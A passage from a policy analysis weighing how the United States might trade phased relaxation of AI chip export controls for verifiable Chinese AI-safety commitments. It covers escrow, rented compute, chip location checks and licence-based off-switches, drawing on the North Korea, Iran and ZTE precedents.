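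A threat alone would also leave China in second place, so Beijing might sign under pressure and then look for ways to cheat. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) suggested that the two countries jointly back the world's best AI lab, which would address this problem directly. Combining the threat with some form of shared access would make China's promise more durable, but it would also bring back the problem of what Washington could withdraw.

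### Chip access for countries that accept inspection

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NPT restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. Under the proposed agreement, an International AI Agency would set similar safeguards for advanced AI, and members would not export large quantities of the best chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. A country that later came into compliance could ask the members to reassess.

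He sets out four phases:

1. Chip companies give each advanced chip an identity and record its movements in a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to start.
2. Suppliers document who is responsible for each chip, and auditors make random checks.
3. Members require security features in the chips, which could include location checks or ways to disable them remotely.
4. Members withhold advanced chips from countries outside the agency.

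The ability to find chips therefore comes before any bargain over them. Belfield's plan, like the yearly supply of replacements in the model above, relies on chips losing value.

Belfield doubts that China would join at the start, citing general hostility between the two countries, China's objections to the chip controls, and American fears of espionage. He thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely. He answers the charge that the plan would antagonise Beijing by noting that the existing controls shut China out completely, while his agreement would give it a way in.

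That defence has weakened since 2024. Washington now licenses H200 sales to China without asking it to join anything, so membership would have to offer China more than American exporters are already allowed to sell it. Belfield also expected the United States and its allies to keep control of the supply of the best chips. The research firm TrendForce, cited by The Korea Times, forecasts that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market will fall from 34 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026. Exclusion would therefore hurt China less, though these figures don't show that Chinese chips are as good.

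Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build. The IAEA took thirteen years after its founding to agree on its model inspection rules. A government that feared a decisive moment in the next few years could not wait for all four phases.

### A fixed ceiling or a sliding scale

Governments could also relax controls by formula. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, written after Washington reversed its ban on the H20 in July 2025, contrasts two ways of limiting what American companies may sell. Under the Biden administration's "freeze-in-place" approach, the United States set a ceiling on chip performance and kept it there or lowered it, so that the gap between the ceiling and the best American chips widened as those chips improved. Under a sliding scale, the ceiling rises as Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers improve, so that Nvidia can keep competing in China.

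Rhodium Group reads the sliding scale as applying to finished chips but not to chipmaking equipment. Nvidia does not want to help its Chinese competitors make more chips, and the administration wanted to slow Huawei down. Excluding equipment avoids the concession that is hardest to undo.

A sliding scale complicates a bargain because it relaxes the controls as Chinese chips improve, whatever China does about AI safety. Rhodium Group adds that it rewards Beijing for backing its own chipmakers, since each improvement in their chips requires Washington to loosen the controls further. If Washington set the limit at the level of Huawei's 910C, American companies could sell China chips about five times as fast as the H20, leaving only faster chips to exchange for commitments.

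With a fixed ceiling, each relaxation is a deliberate choice, so Washington can ask for something in return. But a fixed ceiling also loses value over time, because permission to buy American chips is worth little once Chinese factories can supply enough chips of the same quality.

In their AI Frontiers plan for pegging American chip exports to China's own chips, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Noah Tan put the American advantage in compute at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1 and would aim for perhaps 8 or 9 to 1. They would count only the chips that China can make in large quantities, so that one impressive prototype could not raise the export limit. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, has proposed an on-off rule that would stop sales whenever the advantage falls below 10 to 1.

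The United States has already relaxed its chip controls in steps, first for the H20 and then for the H200, and has asked for money in return. Bauerle Danzman (2026), in *A Strategy of Extraction*, recounts how President Trump first demanded 20 percent of the revenue from the sales resumed in August 2025, then settled for 15 percent after negotiating with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Both steps could have been part of a phased exchange for Chinese commitments, but China made no promise on AI safety for either.

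### Choices in a phased schedule

Phased relaxation means loosening the controls in steps, each conditional on China having kept its commitments so far. The losses described in earlier sections suggest starting with rented compute, then older chips, then newer ones, while keeping the controls on chipmaking equipment, spare parts and high-bandwidth memory. An older chip is a sensible early choice only if it adds little to what China can already get, and the H200 would add a lot.

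ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented compute makes up about a fifth of China's supply and a third of the compute Chinese developers can use to train the most advanced models. The November rule on rentals doesn't specify what officials must weigh when they review applications, so the Commerce Department could consider Chinese conduct.

Phased relaxation doesn't work if buyers can get the same chips by other routes. In its December 2026 note, Rhodium Group calls stopping smuggling and unregulated rental a precondition for any coherent policy, whether strict or transactional. A company that already has smuggled Blackwell chips has little reason to keep commitments in order to receive H200s.

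**The size of each step.** Small steps limit the loss from any one breach, for the reasons Fearon, Lockwood and Thomas gave. How small they should be depends on how quickly Washington can react:

chips at risk = monthly deliveries × (months to detect a breach + months to stop shipments)

If China received 50,000 chips a month, and it took three months to notice a breach and another month to stop shipments, China could collect 200,000 chips while violating its commitments. If nobody could detect the breach, relaxing controls in smaller steps would only slow China's accumulation of chips.

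Officials could easily confirm that Beijing has issued a rule, but that is weak evidence that anyone obeys it. Inspectors' reports and a period without violations would be better evidence, and both take time. If the schedule allowed three months for a check that needs a year, officials would have to either delay the next delivery of chips, which China could call a breach, or go ahead without proof of compliance.

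The time available for inspection also shrinks. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that compute keeps growing even when everybody respects a pause, so a secret effort could reach the frozen frontier faster each year. The data centre in the earlier example, with 100,000 H100s, needed about 12 days for a run of 10^26 calculations. If its compute grew 2.6-fold a year, the same run would take less than two days after two years. Later steps therefore need faster inspection than early ones, even if the cap on training stays the same.

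Washington could decide for itself whether each delivery goes ahead, as it does with export licences. This would be quick, but China would fear that American politics would decide each case. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by MIRI researchers, gives authority to an executive council whose only initial members are the United States and China. A two-member council cannot break a tie, so the two countries would have to agree in advance whether a disagreement stops the next delivery or lets it go ahead. An outside agency like Belfield's could break the tie, but it does not exist yet.

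A numerical formula avoids the need for a judge, but the numbers themselves can be disputed. Phillips-Robins and Tan mention that American officials estimated Huawei's AI chip output for 2025 at 200,000, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put it at about 800,000. Moolenaar would have the intelligence agencies estimate the compute ratio once a year. Phillips-Robins and Tan doubt that the agencies are well suited to the task, and warn that a mistake could lead to a year of wrongly approved orders, whose effects would last as long as the chips. A compute ratio also doesn't measure China's behaviour, so a safety deal would need a second test.

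A snapback is a rule that quickly restores suspended restrictions if the other side breaks its commitments. For chips, it could stop new sales, end rentals and block parts and servicing, but it could not recover chips already sold, models already trained or skills already learned. American law would not delay it much, because the Commerce Department can restrict a chip by letter without first publishing a rule, as it did when it wrote to Nvidia about the H20 on 9 April 2025.

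### A schedule in four steps

In the following hypothetical schedule, China completes its part before each American step. The schedule counts an H200 as one H100 because the two have the same processing speed.

| Step | China first | Then the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | Lists its data centres above 10 megawatts and agrees to report serious accidents | Licenses the rental of compute worth 300,000 H100s |
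| 2 (month 6) | Brings in a rule against publishing the weights of its most capable models | Sells 100,000 H200s |
| 3 (month 12) | Admits inspectors to the listed data centres | Sells 200,000 more H200s |
| 4 (month 18) | Accepts a cap on training that inspectors check | Sells newer chips worth 300,000 H100s, and the same again every year while China complies |

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers were renting advanced compute equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s in November 2026. The rentals in step 1 would equal about a quarter of that. The United States supplies no chipmaking equipment, parts or high-bandwidth memory at any stage.

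Suppose the deal collapses the day after one of the American steps, and the United States immediately stops everything it can. The next table shows how much of the compute planned for the first three years China would already have used or would keep. The middle column counts every hour of use equally. The last column values compute by its share of a world stock that grows 2.6-fold a year, so an hour in the first year counts for more than a later one. Neither column accounts for chip failures.

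| Deal collapses just after | Beyond recall, all hours equal | Beyond recall, as a share of world compute |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Step 2 | 19% | 36% |
| Step 3 | 44% | 65% |
| Step 4 | 72% | 86% |

After step 2, Washington can still withhold the remaining rentals and all the larger sales. After step 4, it can still withhold the rest of the rental period and future yearly sales. By then China would own 600,000 chips and any models it had trained in 18 months of renting, and Washington could not take these back.

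The order of the steps matters a great deal at the beginning. If the United States made the same deliveries in reverse, starting with the 300,000 newer chips and opening rentals last, it could not take back about 41 percent of the compute after the first day, counting all hours equally. Under the order in the table, Washington would hold back more than 41 percent until the end of the first year.

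The gap between the two columns shows that a fixed yearly quota of 300,000 H100s' worth of chips would become a weaker inducement each year, because the rest of the world keeps adding to its stock. To keep the inducement steady, Washington would have to raise the quota in line with the world stock, or define it as a share of American purchases, as the January 2026 rule does by capping it at one half. It would also have to avoid naming a final year, so that neither side could identify a last delivery in advance.

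Detecting violations quickly matters as much as the order of the steps. If China began breaking its promises just after step 2 and nobody noticed until step 4, the share of concessions that could not be taken back would rise from 19 percent to 72 percent. The schedule is therefore weakest where it depends on something inspectors cannot see, such as a training run at an undeclared site.

The chips that China keeps also protect it. If Washington walked away after step 3 with a list of Chinese data centres, Beijing would still have 300,000 chips and a year of rented compute. A schedule that let the United States take back everything would be safer for Washington, but it would make China much less likely to show its data centres to inspectors.

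### North Korea: holding back the key parts

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze the reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, which could produce plutonium for bombs, under IAEA monitoring. An international consortium would build North Korea two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making bomb material. Until the first one was running, the United States would arrange deliveries of 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year.

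The negotiators split the reactor project so that the consortium would complete a significant part of the construction but deliver the key nuclear components only after North Korea had satisfied the inspectors about its past production of plutonium. The IAEA expected this verification to take three to four years. North Korea would begin dismantling its old facilities when the first new reactor was finished, and would complete the dismantling when the second was.

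The project fell far behind schedule, and builders poured the first concrete for the reactors in August 2002, almost eight years after the signing. In October American officials accused North Korea of running a secret uranium-enrichment programme, and the consortium stopped the oil shipments soon afterwards. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The consortium formally ended the project in 2006 without delivering any key components.

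Holding back those components worked as intended, because the United States and its partners never handed over a working reactor. They did lose the oil and more than a billion dollars of construction, most of it paid for by South Korea. The plutonium freeze also lasted about eight years, but it did not stop North Korea from pursuing uranium elsewhere. About 8,000 spent fuel rods stayed in the country under seal, and North Korea said in 2003 that it had extracted their plutonium.

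The comparison with chips fails on the most important point, the seller's ability to withhold something essential until the end. A reactor cannot run without its core, so the last parts carry nearly all the value. A shipment of H200s is useful from the first few hundred chips, and the seller has nothing essential to hold back unless it can lock the chips themselves. A chip production line is a better match because Washington could deliver an indispensable machine last, though China could still use some of the earlier machines in its existing factories.

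### Iran: a snapback that took years

Iran reached its nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China on 14 July 2015. Iran had to do most of its part first. It cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100, sent most of its enriched uranium abroad and filled a reactor core with concrete. When the IAEA confirmed this on 16 January 2016, the other parties lifted their main nuclear sanctions.

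Under the snapback in a United Nations Security Council resolution, any party to the Iran deal could complain of serious non-performance, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the return of the sanctions.

President Trump left the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was within its limits. Iran kept to the main limits for about a year and then exceeded them in stages. In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger the UN snapback, but most Council members said it had given up the right to do so by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered it on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the snapback right was due to expire, and UN sanctions returned at the end of September. Iran,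 Russia and China rejected the move as invalid.

The IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, although the deal's limit was 3.67 percent. Restoring the sanctions did not remove this uranium. The procedure for restoring them took only 30 days, but the European governments waited six years to use it because they hoped to save the agreement, and an approaching deadline finally forced the decision.

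Washington could restore chip controls faster than sanctions on Iran, because it would not need the Security Council. It would need Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan to cooperate on some items, but there are far fewer makers of advanced chips than buyers of oil. Chips are a harder case because they accumulate. Iran had to find buyers for its oil every month, so sanctions began to hurt soon after they returned, while a Chinese data centre would keep running on the chips it already had. In exchange for sanctions relief, Iran also gave up centrifuges and uranium that inspectors could count, and much of what China might promise is harder to count.

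The Iran nuclear deal first broke down because the United States left, and the snapback provision gave Iran no remedy for that except to stop complying. A chip agreement would need a remedy for China in case the United States broke it. Beijing might find it most convincing to be allowed to keep the chips already delivered.

### The US-China truce: suspensions with an expiry date

At a summit in South Korea on 30 October 2025, the United States and China agreed to suspend some of their controls on each other. TBPN's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) calls the agreement a freeze for a freeze, in which Washington suspended its rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies and Beijing paused new restrictions on rare earths. In November, China also suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, until 27 November 2026.

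When each government suspends its controls for short terms, either can let its own suspension expire if it is unhappy with the other, and the old controls return without an accusation or a vote. Most phased deals instead require someone to decide that the other side has broken the agreement. The short terms also give each side a reason to behave well as a deadline approaches.

The truce has held so far, but although it was meant to restrain China, it has also restrained the United States. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 Washington was avoiding new export controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage, for fear of upsetting the truce. The same fear could keep Washington from using a snapback.

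When Washington issued its rule on rented compute while the truce was in force, Beijing protested but still extended its pause on the mineral ban to 10 January 2027, when other parts of the truce expire. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University, quoted in Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, said that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but still had "a re-escalation switch". GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* predicts that Congress will attach further export controls to the annual defence bill, which could test Beijing's patience.

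The dispute over the rental rule shows that suspending old controls does not settle whether new ones are a breach. A chip deal would have to specify which new restrictions each side agrees not to impose.

The truce is a poor guide to chips in other respects. Both sides paused export controls, and each could reinstate its own within days. Customs records show whether minerals are moving. Factories use up gallium, and China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity supply, so a renewed ban would begin to hurt manufacturers as their stocks ran down. If a one-year suspension of the chip controls expired, sales would stop, but the chips already bought would remain in China.

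## Escrow and access that can be switched off

If Washington could only halt new sales, China would keep everything already delivered. To do better, Washington would have to keep control of part of what it delivers or take something valuable from China as security. Escrow and revocable access are both ways to do this, and people often confuse them.

In escrow, a third party holds an asset and releases it only when the parties have met conditions they agreed on beforehand. Neither party can take the asset on its own. A house buyer's deposit often works this way, with a lawyer holding the money until the sale completes.

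A cloud account is not escrow, because the provider is the seller and can close the account itself. A chip with an off-switch isn't escrow either if the seller holds the switch. "Key escrow" is a different arrangement despite its name. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* recounts that in 1993 the US government introduced the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that used key escrow to give the government a way in. Officials would have held copies of the keys so that they could read messages, and users could never have earned those copies back.

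### Money in escrow: the ZTE settlement

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, admitted 380 violations of American export rules in a March 2017 settlement. A year later it told the Bureau of Industry and Security that it had made false statements about disciplining 39 employees involved. On 15 April 2018 the bureau activated a ban on exports to ZTE that the settlement had suspended. Within weeks ZTE said that its main operations had stopped, and President Trump announced he was working with President Xi to get the company back into business.

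The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Superseding Settlement Agreement*, reached that June, set a total penalty of $1.761 billion. ZTE had already paid $361 million. It had to pay another $1 billion within 60 days and place the last $400 million in escrow for ten years. ZTE chose the bank, which had to be headquartered in the United States and approved by the bureau. ZTE would get the escrowed money back if it complied for the full term. Otherwise, the bureau could claim all or part of it, and the bank had to pay as soon as it received a copy of the bureau's order.

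The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) ended the export ban on 13 July, once the $400 million was in escrow. A new breach could bring the ban back for ten years. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018), Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross described the escrow, the suspended ban and a compliance team "selected by and answerable to the Department" as parts of one system. ZTE paid for the team, which had access to the company's staff and records and reported to both ZTE's board and the bureau.

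This arrangement met only part of the strict definition of escrow. A bank held the money, but the bureau alone decided whether ZTE had broken the conditions. ZTE accepted those terms because it could not operate without American parts. Beijing is under much less pressure and would want someone else to judge its conduct.

The suspended ban was probably the stronger deterrent, since it threatened the whole company. But Washington had imposed such a ban in April and lifted it in July after the president stepped in, so a Chinese buyer might conclude that an American cut-off is open to negotiation.

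### How large a deposit China would need to make

In a chip trade, China could deposit money that it would forfeit if it broke its pledge. The deposit would be what Oliver Williamson called a hostage. The United States would be compensated but would not get the chips back.

Suppose, as in the earlier model, that the pledge costs China 5 a year and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose also that the United States delivers all the chips at the start, so the deposit is China's only reason to comply. If the account pays no interest and China gets the deposit *h* back after *n* years, the pledge holds when

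0.9^*n* × *h* ≥ 5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) ÷ (1 − 0.9)

The holder could instead return the money in equal yearly parts. Each part must then be at least 5 ÷ 0.9, or about 5.6, to be worth a year of compliance. The table gives the smallest deposit that works.

| Length of the pledge | Deposit returned in one sum at the end | Deposit returned in yearly parts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 18.6 | 16.7 |
| 5 years | 34.7 | 27.8 |
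| 10 years | 93.4 | 55.6 |

A year of American chip access was worth 10 in that model, so a ten-year pledge would need a deposit worth between five and ten years of access. Yearly refunds reduce the deposit needed because China gets some of its money back sooner. A deposit also avoids the problem of a known last delivery, since China would still have something to lose in the final year.

A cash deposit is poor security against a breach that brings a large military gain, because a government might gladly forfeit the money. The deposit would also have to come from whoever decides whether to keep the pledge. If Tencent put up the money and Beijing broke the pledge, Tencent would bear the loss.

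### Chips held or hosted in a third country

A neutral country could hold the chips and hand them over as China carried out its promises. The roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 were in a somewhat similar position, but they were there because of Beijing's import limits rather than under a bargain. Storage also wastes the chips, because at the 2.6-fold yearly growth assumed earlier, a chip's share of the world's compute falls 38 percent during six months in a warehouse.

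It would make more sense to run the chips in the third country and let Chinese companies use them over a network. The host government or the data centre's owner could then end the access. Chinese customers would keep any models they had trained and downloaded, and would want a refund if they had paid for the chips.

This design depends on the host, and a commercial operator that earns its money from Chinese customers has little reason to police them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. A host government would be a more reliable holder, although countries such as Malaysia and Singapore depend on trade with both the United States and China.

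### Chips that report their location

Washington would want to know whether hosted chips had left the host country. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, looked for checks that the United States could put into use within about a year. One is delay-based location verification, in which a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. The chip signs its answer with a unique built-in key. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets an upper limit on the distance:

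distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of that server. A chip that replied this quickly to a server in Singapore could not be in China, whose nearest province is more than 1,800 kilometres away.

Researchers have tried a simple version on Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites the same underlying study for a total of under $1 million over several years. Both estimates are tiny compared with Nvidia's revenue. The method works only on chips that are installed and connected to a network, so it would not help with chips in a warehouse.

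Inspectors could also pick chips at random and ask the owner to send them to an American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. If a tenth of the chips were missing, a request for 20 would include at least one missing chip 88 percent of the time. If only 1 percent were missing, inspectors would need to request about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of including one. Avellar and Grunewald think owners could meet such requests, because data centres already replace faulty chips. In one group of 1,056 chips, operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year.

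On-site inspections are the most established check, but they are expensive and inspectors can be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and alleged that they had deceived inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald propose checking chips' locations continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

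In early December 2026 Congress was close to requiring location checks by law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that party leaders had agreed to add the Chip Security Act, which covers exported advanced AI chips, to the annual defence bill. Location checks would show Washington that chips had moved, but they could not bring the chips back or stop them working.

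### Rented compute and the unknown customer

A provider that rents out compute can withhold any hours the customer has not yet used. Washington can order an American provider to stop, and a foreign provider has to consider whether it could still buy more American chips if it refused to stop.

In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Chris McGuire said that shutting off Chinese use of American clouds would work if Washington knew that everything Chinese developers were doing ran on those clouds. He claimed only that this would give "a little bit more control". At the time, he said, DeepSeek could lawfully have trained a model entirely on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's cloud. When Sebastian Mallaby pressed him on how anyone would identify the Chinese accounts, McGuire replied that the Biden administration had introduced some restrictions just before it left office and the Trump administration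 had removed them.

The November 2026 rule on remote access has since made chip rental to Chinese companies subject to licensing. Under the rule, chip exporters are also expected to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them, according to The National Law Review. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the doubt before shipping.

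A formal deal would make part of the problem easier, because Chinese companies would have to identify themselves to get licensed compute. Companies that rented without a licence would still be a difficulty. If the existing rentals, which ChinaTalk put at about 1.2 million H100s, continued and a deal added 300,000, ending the licensed part would remove only a fifth of China's rented compute. If the November rule had already ended the existing rentals, the same step would remove all of it. The strength of the threat to cut off licensed customers therefore depends on how well unlicensed rentals are policed.

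Avellar and Grunewald suggest that exporters search corporate records for hidden links between a buyer and restricted companies. This works well before a sale but does not show what happens afterwards, so they also propose auditing how much capacity cloud providers have supplied to each customer. They rate this new method as moderately effective. Ansari considers coordination among providers the harder task, because a customer turned away by one provider can divide its work among several others.

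Providers can also monitor how customers use the chips. Ansari cites tests in which software identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. Those tests involved cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who try to disguise their work.

Chinese customers would worry that the provider could look at their models and data. Recent Nvidia chips can shield a computation even from the machine's owner. Ansari reports that this protection did not yet extend to work spread over many chips, which includes all large training runs.

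### Chips that need a renewed licence

A chip that stopped working without regular permission would let Washington withdraw something it had already sold. James Petrie, a researcher on AI hardware, has designed such a chip. It would contain thousands of small security blocks, each controlling an essential piece of circuitry. A licence would give each block an allowance of computation, and the block would stop its part of the chip once that allowance was used up. With 10,000 blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, the system would take up less than 1 percent of an H100.

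The research organisation RAND has described a gentler version, in which a chip with an expired licence would slow to 1 percent of its normal speed. The commercial idea is not entirely new, since Intel has sold processors with extra features that customers can pay to unlock.

The protection depends on how long each licence lasts:

months of use after a breach = months to detect it + months left on the licence

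If Washington needed three months to notice a breach and renewed licences monthly, China would get at most four more months of use after the breach. The next table applies one-month licences to the earlier four-step schedule, in which the United States opened rentals first and then sold chips in growing numbers. It assumes the deal collapses just after a step and Washington notices at once. The figures show how much of three years' planned compute China would already have used or could still use.

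| Deal collapses just after | Chips sold outright | Chips on one-month licences |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2 (month 6) | 19% | 7% |
| Step 3 (month 12) | 44% | 17% |
| Step 4 (month 18) | 72% | 33% |

Licences would cut the irreversible part of the trade by more than half. Most of the rest is compute that China would have used before the deal collapsed, which no design can recover.

No chip with such an off-switch exists. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware in April 2026 and placed hardware off-switches among those that still need research and lack working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the feature, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have it. If work began in December 2026, the first chips would be ready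 between mid-2028 and late 2030, and widespread between mid-2032 and late 2034.

A simpler licence could use security features already in commercial chips and might be ready sooner. Ansari doubts that it would be secure against a government that possessed the chips, as Beijing would.

Ansari and the September paper by Avellar and Grunewald broadly agree about what is close. The table compares their ratings. A dash means the paper's list of ratings has no direct equivalent.

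| Mechanism | What it does | Ansari | Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider closes a cloud account | Stops further use | Usable now | – |
| On-site inspection | Confirms which chips are there | Usable now | Established, highly effective |
| Customer identity checks | Show who is buying or renting | Near-term | Established, moderately effective |
| Location check by reply time | Limits where a chip can be | Near-term | New, highly effective |
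| Audit of cloud capacity | Shows who received how much compute | – | New, moderately effective |
| Renewable licence or off-switch in the chip | Stops a chip after sale | Needs research | – |
| Keys held jointly by several parties | Require shared approval | Speculative | – |

Avellar and Grunewald say their methods detect violations but do not enforce anything by themselves. Of the methods Ansari considers usable now, only closing cloud accounts can cut off compute that a Chinese company is already using. So for the next few years, a trade that relied on switching off access would have to consist mainly of rentals.

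Staffing is another limit. Avellar and Grunewald judge that the Bureau of Industry and Security has too little money and outdated technology for the checks it already does, and that the $450 million the administration requested for 2027 would not fully close the gap. They propose giving much of the work to private auditors, but the bureau has no system yet for approving them.

### Machines that need the maker's servicing

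Washington's main leverage over chipmaking equipment already in China is the manufacturer's servicing. If that servicing were withdrawn, production lines would slowly degrade, as described earlier. Manufacturers could increase this leverage by leasing machines, supplying spare parts a few months at a time and having their own engineers do the calibration.

McGuire says five companies make the vast majority of advanced equipment. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research are American, ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron is Japanese. The Dutch and Japanese governments might hesitate to join a cut-off over an AI pledge they were not party to. ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China, according to Eastland.

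Some chipmaking machines may allow a faster cutoff. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its most advanced machines at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC if China invaded the island. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell those machines to China, and Chinese factories would have reason to refuse older machines that could be disabled remotely.

Congress is moving away from any sale on such terms. The same defence package includes the Match Act, which would tighten restrictions on sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

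### The dispute over backdoors

The strongest obstacle to off-switches is political. On 31 July 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 chip. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, writes that the regulator cited unnamed American experts, who supposedly said that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking, locating and remotely disabling its chips. The regulator also pointed to American lawmakers' demands for tracking; the Chip Security Act had been before the House since May.

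China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia under the country's laws on network security, data security and personal information, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, as Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) notes. But this one signaled to Chinese companies that the chip was politically risky.

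Ansari's ratings suggest that the regulator exaggerated how mature disabling technology is, at least for a switch that could withstand a determined owner. They don't show whether the H20 contained something secret, and Nvidia could hardly prove that it did not.

Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors and argued in an article that chips should never have kill switches. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia accepts software that reports on a chip with the user's knowledge and consent. It objects partly to secrecy, and a licence that both governments had written into an agreement would not be secret. Its other argument is that a mechanism able to stop every chip is a single point of failure that hackers or a hostile state might take over, and disclosing the mechanism would not remove that risk. Nvidia also has a commercial reason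 to object, since buyers would pay less for a chip that someone else could turn off.

The discount could be large, because the risk of an American cut-off applies to every licensed chip already installed, not just to future deliveries as with chips sold outright. At the 20 percent yearly risk used earlier, a licensed chip that would otherwise give five years of service is worth about 46 percent less, before any switching costs. Washington would have to lower the price, offer better chips or ask for a smaller pledge.

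### Who could hold the money or the keys

Hostile governments have used a neutral party to hold assets before. In January 1981 Algeria's central bank held nearly $8 billion of Iranian money, which the United States had frozen, in an account at the Bank of England. It released the money after Algeria certified that 52 American hostages had left Iran. Algeria had mediated between the two governments, and both accepted its certification.

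Algeria had to confirm a single public event, whereas the escrow holder in a chip deal would have to judge, year after year, whether China was respecting a limit on AI training. A foreign bank could hold the money, but it would need inspectors trusted by both governments to tell it when to pay.

It also matters who designed the lock. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider three ways to make security hardware acceptable to rival states. Experts from both sides could review an existing design, though commercial designs are rarely meant to withstand attacks by governments. The two sides could design new hardware together and justify each choice to the other. Or each bloc could supply its own security processor. Every output would pass through both, and the device would lock if their results differed. Aarne and Petrie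 suggest that duplicate parts might raise the cost of security from, say, 5 percent of the chip's price to 10 percent.

They warn against letting one bloc alone design the processor that governs the other's chips, because deliberate flaws in the licence mechanism might let it restrict those chips in unexpected ways. They also propose that an international body oversee the factories and test a random sample of finished devices. Testing one in 1,000 would give a 63 percent chance of including at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices.

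Trustworthy hardware would not settle who gives permission for chips to run. If several parties held the keys jointly, a chip would accept a licence only if enough of them had signed it. Whether this helps depends on how many signatures are required, as shown in the table, which assumes that China always signs for its own chips.

| Signatures a chip needs to keep running | Who could stop the chips |
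|---|---|
| America's | Washington alone |
| Both America's and China's | Washington alone |
| Either America's or China's | Nobody without Beijing's consent |
| Any two of America's, China's and a neutral member's | Washington, if the neutral member also refuses to sign |

Two keys leave China unprotected against an arbitrary cut-off if either government can act alone, and prevent the United States from cutting off access without China's consent if both must agree. Duplicate processors that must agree also allow an arbitrary cut-off, because either bloc could make the device lock. Only the arrangement with a neutral member resembles escrow, since neither government can decide alone.

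The neutral member would have great power over China's data centres, and both governments would try to influence it. An international agency of the kind Haydn Belfield proposed could fill this role, but nobody has created one. A panel of several countries would be harder to pressure than a single country, though slower to decide.

Ansari rates multiparty control as speculative. It has no prototype, and its designers have not settled how to choose the signatories or what should happen when one does not respond. If the neutral member did not respond during a crisis, China would need America's signature, and Washington could again stop the chips alone.

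## Does any relaxation give away lasting leverage?

Deposits, rentals and chip licences would limit what Washington loses in a trade. Some opponents would reject even a carefully designed trade, because they see the controls as an advantage the United States should keep. Supporters answer that the advantage is shrinking anyway, so Washington should get something for it while it can. Both camps call this advantage leverage, but they usually mean different things by it.

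### Denial value and bargaining value

Opponents of a trade mostly focus on a control's denial value, which is the benefit of slowing China whether or not Washington ever bargains with the control. Supporters mostly focus on its bargaining value, which depends on what Beijing would concede to have it relaxed.

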